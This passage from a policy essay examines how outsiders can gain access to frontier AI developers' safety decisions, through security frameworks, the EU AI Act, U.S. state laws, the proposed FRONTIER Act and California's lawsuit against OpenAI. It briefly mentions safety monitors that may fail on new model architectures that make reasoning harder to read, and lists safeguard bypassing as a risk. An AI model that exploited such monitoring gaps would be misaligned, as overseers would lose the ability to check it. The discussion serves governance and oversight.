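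A duty to reply makes a company's silence easy to notice and gives the next assessor a dated promise to check, though the company need not follow the advice. The reply alone is weak evidence that the company has solved the problem. METR and Redwood, for example, had not verified OpenAI's fixes after the summer's monitoring review. Assessors could set a deadline for fixes and then repeat the test that exposed the weakness.

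### Trade secrets, security and confidential reports

Companies have good reasons to worry about what assessors might reveal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, identify seven security risks of giving outsiders access to closed AI models:

- Theft of the model.
- Reconstruction of its capabilities.
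- Manipulation of the model.
- Bypassing of its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure of sensitive information.
- Compromise of the credentials that evaluators use to log in.
- Access that persists after it should have ended.

Their matrix rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, from asking the model questions to examining its internal workings, training data and the computers that run it. They recommend technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assign responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator's access might cover only the systems needed for the work and expire automatically when the work ends.

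The ratings are indicative and came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total, including people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. The paper excludes evaluations by government regulators, so it can't show how safely a state agency would handle the same material.

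Most of the seven risks arise before anyone writes a report. For example, a thief who steals an assessor's password can do damage even if the assessor publishes nothing. Limits on passwords, devices and copying address that danger, but letting a company edit the conclusions doesn't. The strongest security argument for redaction concerns details that would help someone attack a system or copy a model. If the danger is an unrepaired flaw, the company can ask the assessor to delay publishing the details until it has fixed the flaw.

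Trade secrets are harder to handle because the same information may be essential to a safety assessment. Anthropic does not share its models' architectures, or basic designs, with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. But Balesni and Korbak have warned that some architectures could make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR could test whether Anthropic's monitors still work on a new model, but without knowing the design, it would be less able to predict whether they would fail on the next one.

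The proposal to stop assessors from working at two developers at once involves a similar trade-off. It would make secrets less likely to pass between developers, but it would also reduce the supply of assessors, which is already small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and there are few comparable organisations. A waiting period before an assessor could join a competitor would protect secrets while reducing the supply less, though it might make recruitment harder.

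Confidential reports to a regulator could preserve some of the evidence that companies remove from public ones. Charnock and colleagues propose that, in serious cases, an assessor could write a largely unredacted report for a government body. The agreement would specify in advance which body would receive it and what the assessor must still leave out. Maya's public report could then give her conclusion, and the regulator would see the figure of 12 in 400, the description of the training tasks and the engineer's account.

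The regulator could compare reports on several developers and notice if they all had the same fault. But the public would have to trust it to act, and the New York Fed's experience with Goldman Sachs shows why secret supervision deserves some suspicion. The regulator could reduce that problem by publishing how many confidential reports it received, how many it investigated and how long it took. It would also need excellent security, because an office that held the secrets of every leading AI developer would be an obvious target for spies.

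## What access can the law compel?

The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to it. A law can require a company to give outsiders access. Depending on the law, officials may be able to test a model, demand documents or have an auditor check whether the company has followed its own rules. Even with all of this access, an outsider might not know why the company decided to release the model.

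### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. The Commission must state what it wants, why and by when. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a demand.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, including members of the panel, and can demand access to the model's source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,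 whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission could use these powers to obtain some of the records behind a safety decision. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so the Commission could argue that it needs the reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read before recommending a release. But neither article mentions attending meetings or entering a developer's offices, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Neither article requires the Commission to announce a demand or publish what it learns, so it could have used both powers since enforcement began in August 2026 without the public knowing.

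Charnock and colleagues quote the code of practice's rule that companies "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The company chooses the evaluators, and it can go without them in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

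Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since evaluators are scarce and testing every minor update from scratch would waste their time. But the company itself compares the new model with the earlier one, and the second exception could apply often while evaluators remain scarce.

Under the code, a company that has signed the safety chapter also sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report justifies accepting the remaining risks and describes how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views played a part. The AI Office could check this account against documents it demands under Article 91. The company has to publish at most a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

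### What American states require

California's SB 53 relies on documents and does not require an outside auditor. It covers models trained with more than 100 septillion computational operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

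SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can therefore learn about models that nobody outside the company has tested. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law exempts the summary from public records requests.

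Employees can tell the state what the summaries leave out. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not list outside assessors among the people they can tell, so it would not protect the engineer in the earlier example who told Maya that his team had ignored a fault. If his job qualified and the danger was grave enough, he could get protection by telling the attorney general.

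New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires safety disclosures and incident reports. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services but, like SB 53, does not make developers hire an auditor.

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, SB 315 requires them to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with its rules on frontier AI. Each developer selects its own auditor. The developer must also publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

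An audit of compliance depends heavily on what the company has promised, so a company that expects an audit has a reason to promise little. In the invented decision about Heron, the model's result of 18% was below the company's 20% line, so an auditor might find that the company had followed its framework. She could object to the untested final version or the missing memo only if the company had promised in its framework to test that version or to show written dissent to the panel.

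In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. SB 813 establishes a framework for them and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. A registry can help a company or an insurer find a qualified auditor, but being listed does not give the auditor access to a developer's files.

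### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would compel much more access. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require two kinds of review.

The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but could not make the payment depend on the result. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

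The auditor could have access to any records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company could require her to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

The second review applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation of its choice from those licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, including for models used only internally. She could therefore object that 50 attempts were too few to show that Heron was safely below the line, even if the framework required no more.

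The bill's test for whether safeguards are good enough is debatable. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would want a stricter limit on a risk they had not agreed to take.

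The verifier would be in a much stronger position than the assessors now at OpenAI. At least every six months, she would send her report to the government and the company at the same time and describe any important limits on her access. The company would have 14 days to tell her what it planned to fix, and she would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

A company that refused her access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That would hurt a company just above the revenue threshold, with about $4.6 million in daily revenue, but would matter much less to the largest developers.

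The public would again get a summary and a redacted report, with an explanation of the redactions. The company could remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", though readers may need those details to judge the safeguards. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction they thought too broad, but the bill doesn't give the verifier or the public that right. Officials could read the full report, but the bill exempts it from freedom of information requests.

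Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped draft the bill, argues that competing verifiers would keep up with the science better than fixed rules could. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This gives verifiers some reason to be strict, although companies would prefer to hire lenient ones. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This makes it safer for small organisations to do the work, but it removes another reason to be careful.

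The government would have to give reasons for its own decisions. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court.

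None of this is law, and the bill's text is changing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill went to two House committees and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom had asked in July for powers to act before a catastrophe was imminent. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

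As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers, a clause its sponsors aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Trahan's revision would also let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Companies reasonably object to satisfying several sets of rules, especially if each state requires its own audit. The original clause could have cancelled the Illinois audits before they began, but the bill's own yearly audit would replace them at about the same time. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, large developers would have to hire an auditor by January 2028. Licensed verification would take longer, and the first verifier's report might not arrive until early 2029. The licensing rules would be due in July 2027, the largest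 companies would have up to a year after the first licence was issued to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to report.

Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress meets, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A promise at the White House

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 calls for AI companies to have a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator. The one-page agreement is voluntary and unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how much access the auditors or evaluators would get, who would fund them or how they would report.

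The company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate the terms, and it could apparently keep its promise even with an auditor who sees very little. OpenAI, for example, links its limited November agreements to the accord.

One advantage of the accord is that companies promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, more than a year before the Illinois requirement begins. A public promise can also have legal consequences even if the agreement itself has none. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, a state could argue that the company had misled the public. California makes a similar argument about other safety claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

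### What California's lawsuit could reveal

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, deceived the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

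OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The requests must be relevant to the case, and the parties can normally withhold privileged legal advice. A judge settles disputes about what a party must hand over.

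The allegations in this case could make the handling of July's cyber tests relevant. Bonta's office claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove this, the state would want to know who saw the early warnings, who let the tests continue and whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. METR and Redwood had studied the agents but could not compel those records.

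The state might find it harder to get the records of OpenAI's decision to release Astra. The reported claims mainly concern how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so OpenAI could argue that the release is a separate matter.

Bonta could seek information before he sued. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is true, a subpoena may produce little until a judge enforces it.

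Evidence can disappear in the meantime. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a demand cannot recover messages that are already gone, but it makes later deletions much riskier.

A lawsuit is also an unreliable way to inform the public. A judge can seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before most of the evidence comes out. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's case revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had requested two delays, but the public still doesn't know why the committee requested them.

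Congress can also compel access by subpoena. Democrats will control the House and Senate, and with them the subpoena power, from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A congressional committee does not have to prove that a company broke the law, and it can publish what it finds. The congressional inquiry into aducanumab shows how fully a committee can reconstruct a decision. But that inquiry reported about 18 months after the drug's approval, and politicians choose which decisions to investigate.

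### Does any law reach the decision itself?

The table compares the main instruments. The two reviews in the FRONTIER Act are proposals, and their entries follow the bill as introduced.

| Instrument | What it can open | Who chooses the outsider | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents and the model | The Commission | Articles 91 and 92 require no publication |
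| EU code of practice | The model, and a written account of the decision for the AI Office | The developer chooses the evaluators | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risks |
| California SB 53 | Company documents and some staff reports | No auditor required | Frameworks and release reports, but not reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Company disclosures and incident reports | No auditor required | Safety disclosures |
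| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compliance | The developer | At least the developer's framework |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compliance, records and staff | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether safeguards and governance are adequate | The developer, from licensed organisations | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company | Not settled |
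| California's lawsuit | Records and testimony relevant to the claims | The state brings the case and a judge settles disputes | Unsealed filings and trial evidence |

None of these expressly gives an outsider the right to attend a meeting where a company decides whether to release a model. The FRONTIER Act's verifier would come closest to being able to reconstruct such a decision routinely. She could ask for the test results, the papers the decision makers received and any written dissent, then interview the people involved. But the bill doesn't require a company to record its reasons or the options it rejected, so there might be no record of them for her to request.

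One argument for a legal right to this information is that the current alternatives are limited. An invited assessor has to stay on good terms with the company, and a court usually gets involved only after somebody alleges harm. Requiring every developer to disclose it would also address OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know whether its rivals take comparable precautions.

One argument against a right to attend is that managers could move the candid discussion elsewhere. A right to read the records afterwards would intrude less, but it has a similar weakness, because an engineer who knows that her written objection may help somebody sue her employer might raise it by telephone instead. Providing access also takes time from both sides, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may slow or displace other projects. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated member of staff to handle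 requests.

Companies also worry about losing legal privilege if they show a lawyer's advice to an outsider. American banking law lets banks share privileged material with their federal supervisors without losing privilege against anyone else. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers contains no such rule. Adding one would remove a respectable reason for withholding a safety meeting's papers, though a company could misuse the rule by sending ordinary safety memos through its lawyers to keep them out of court.
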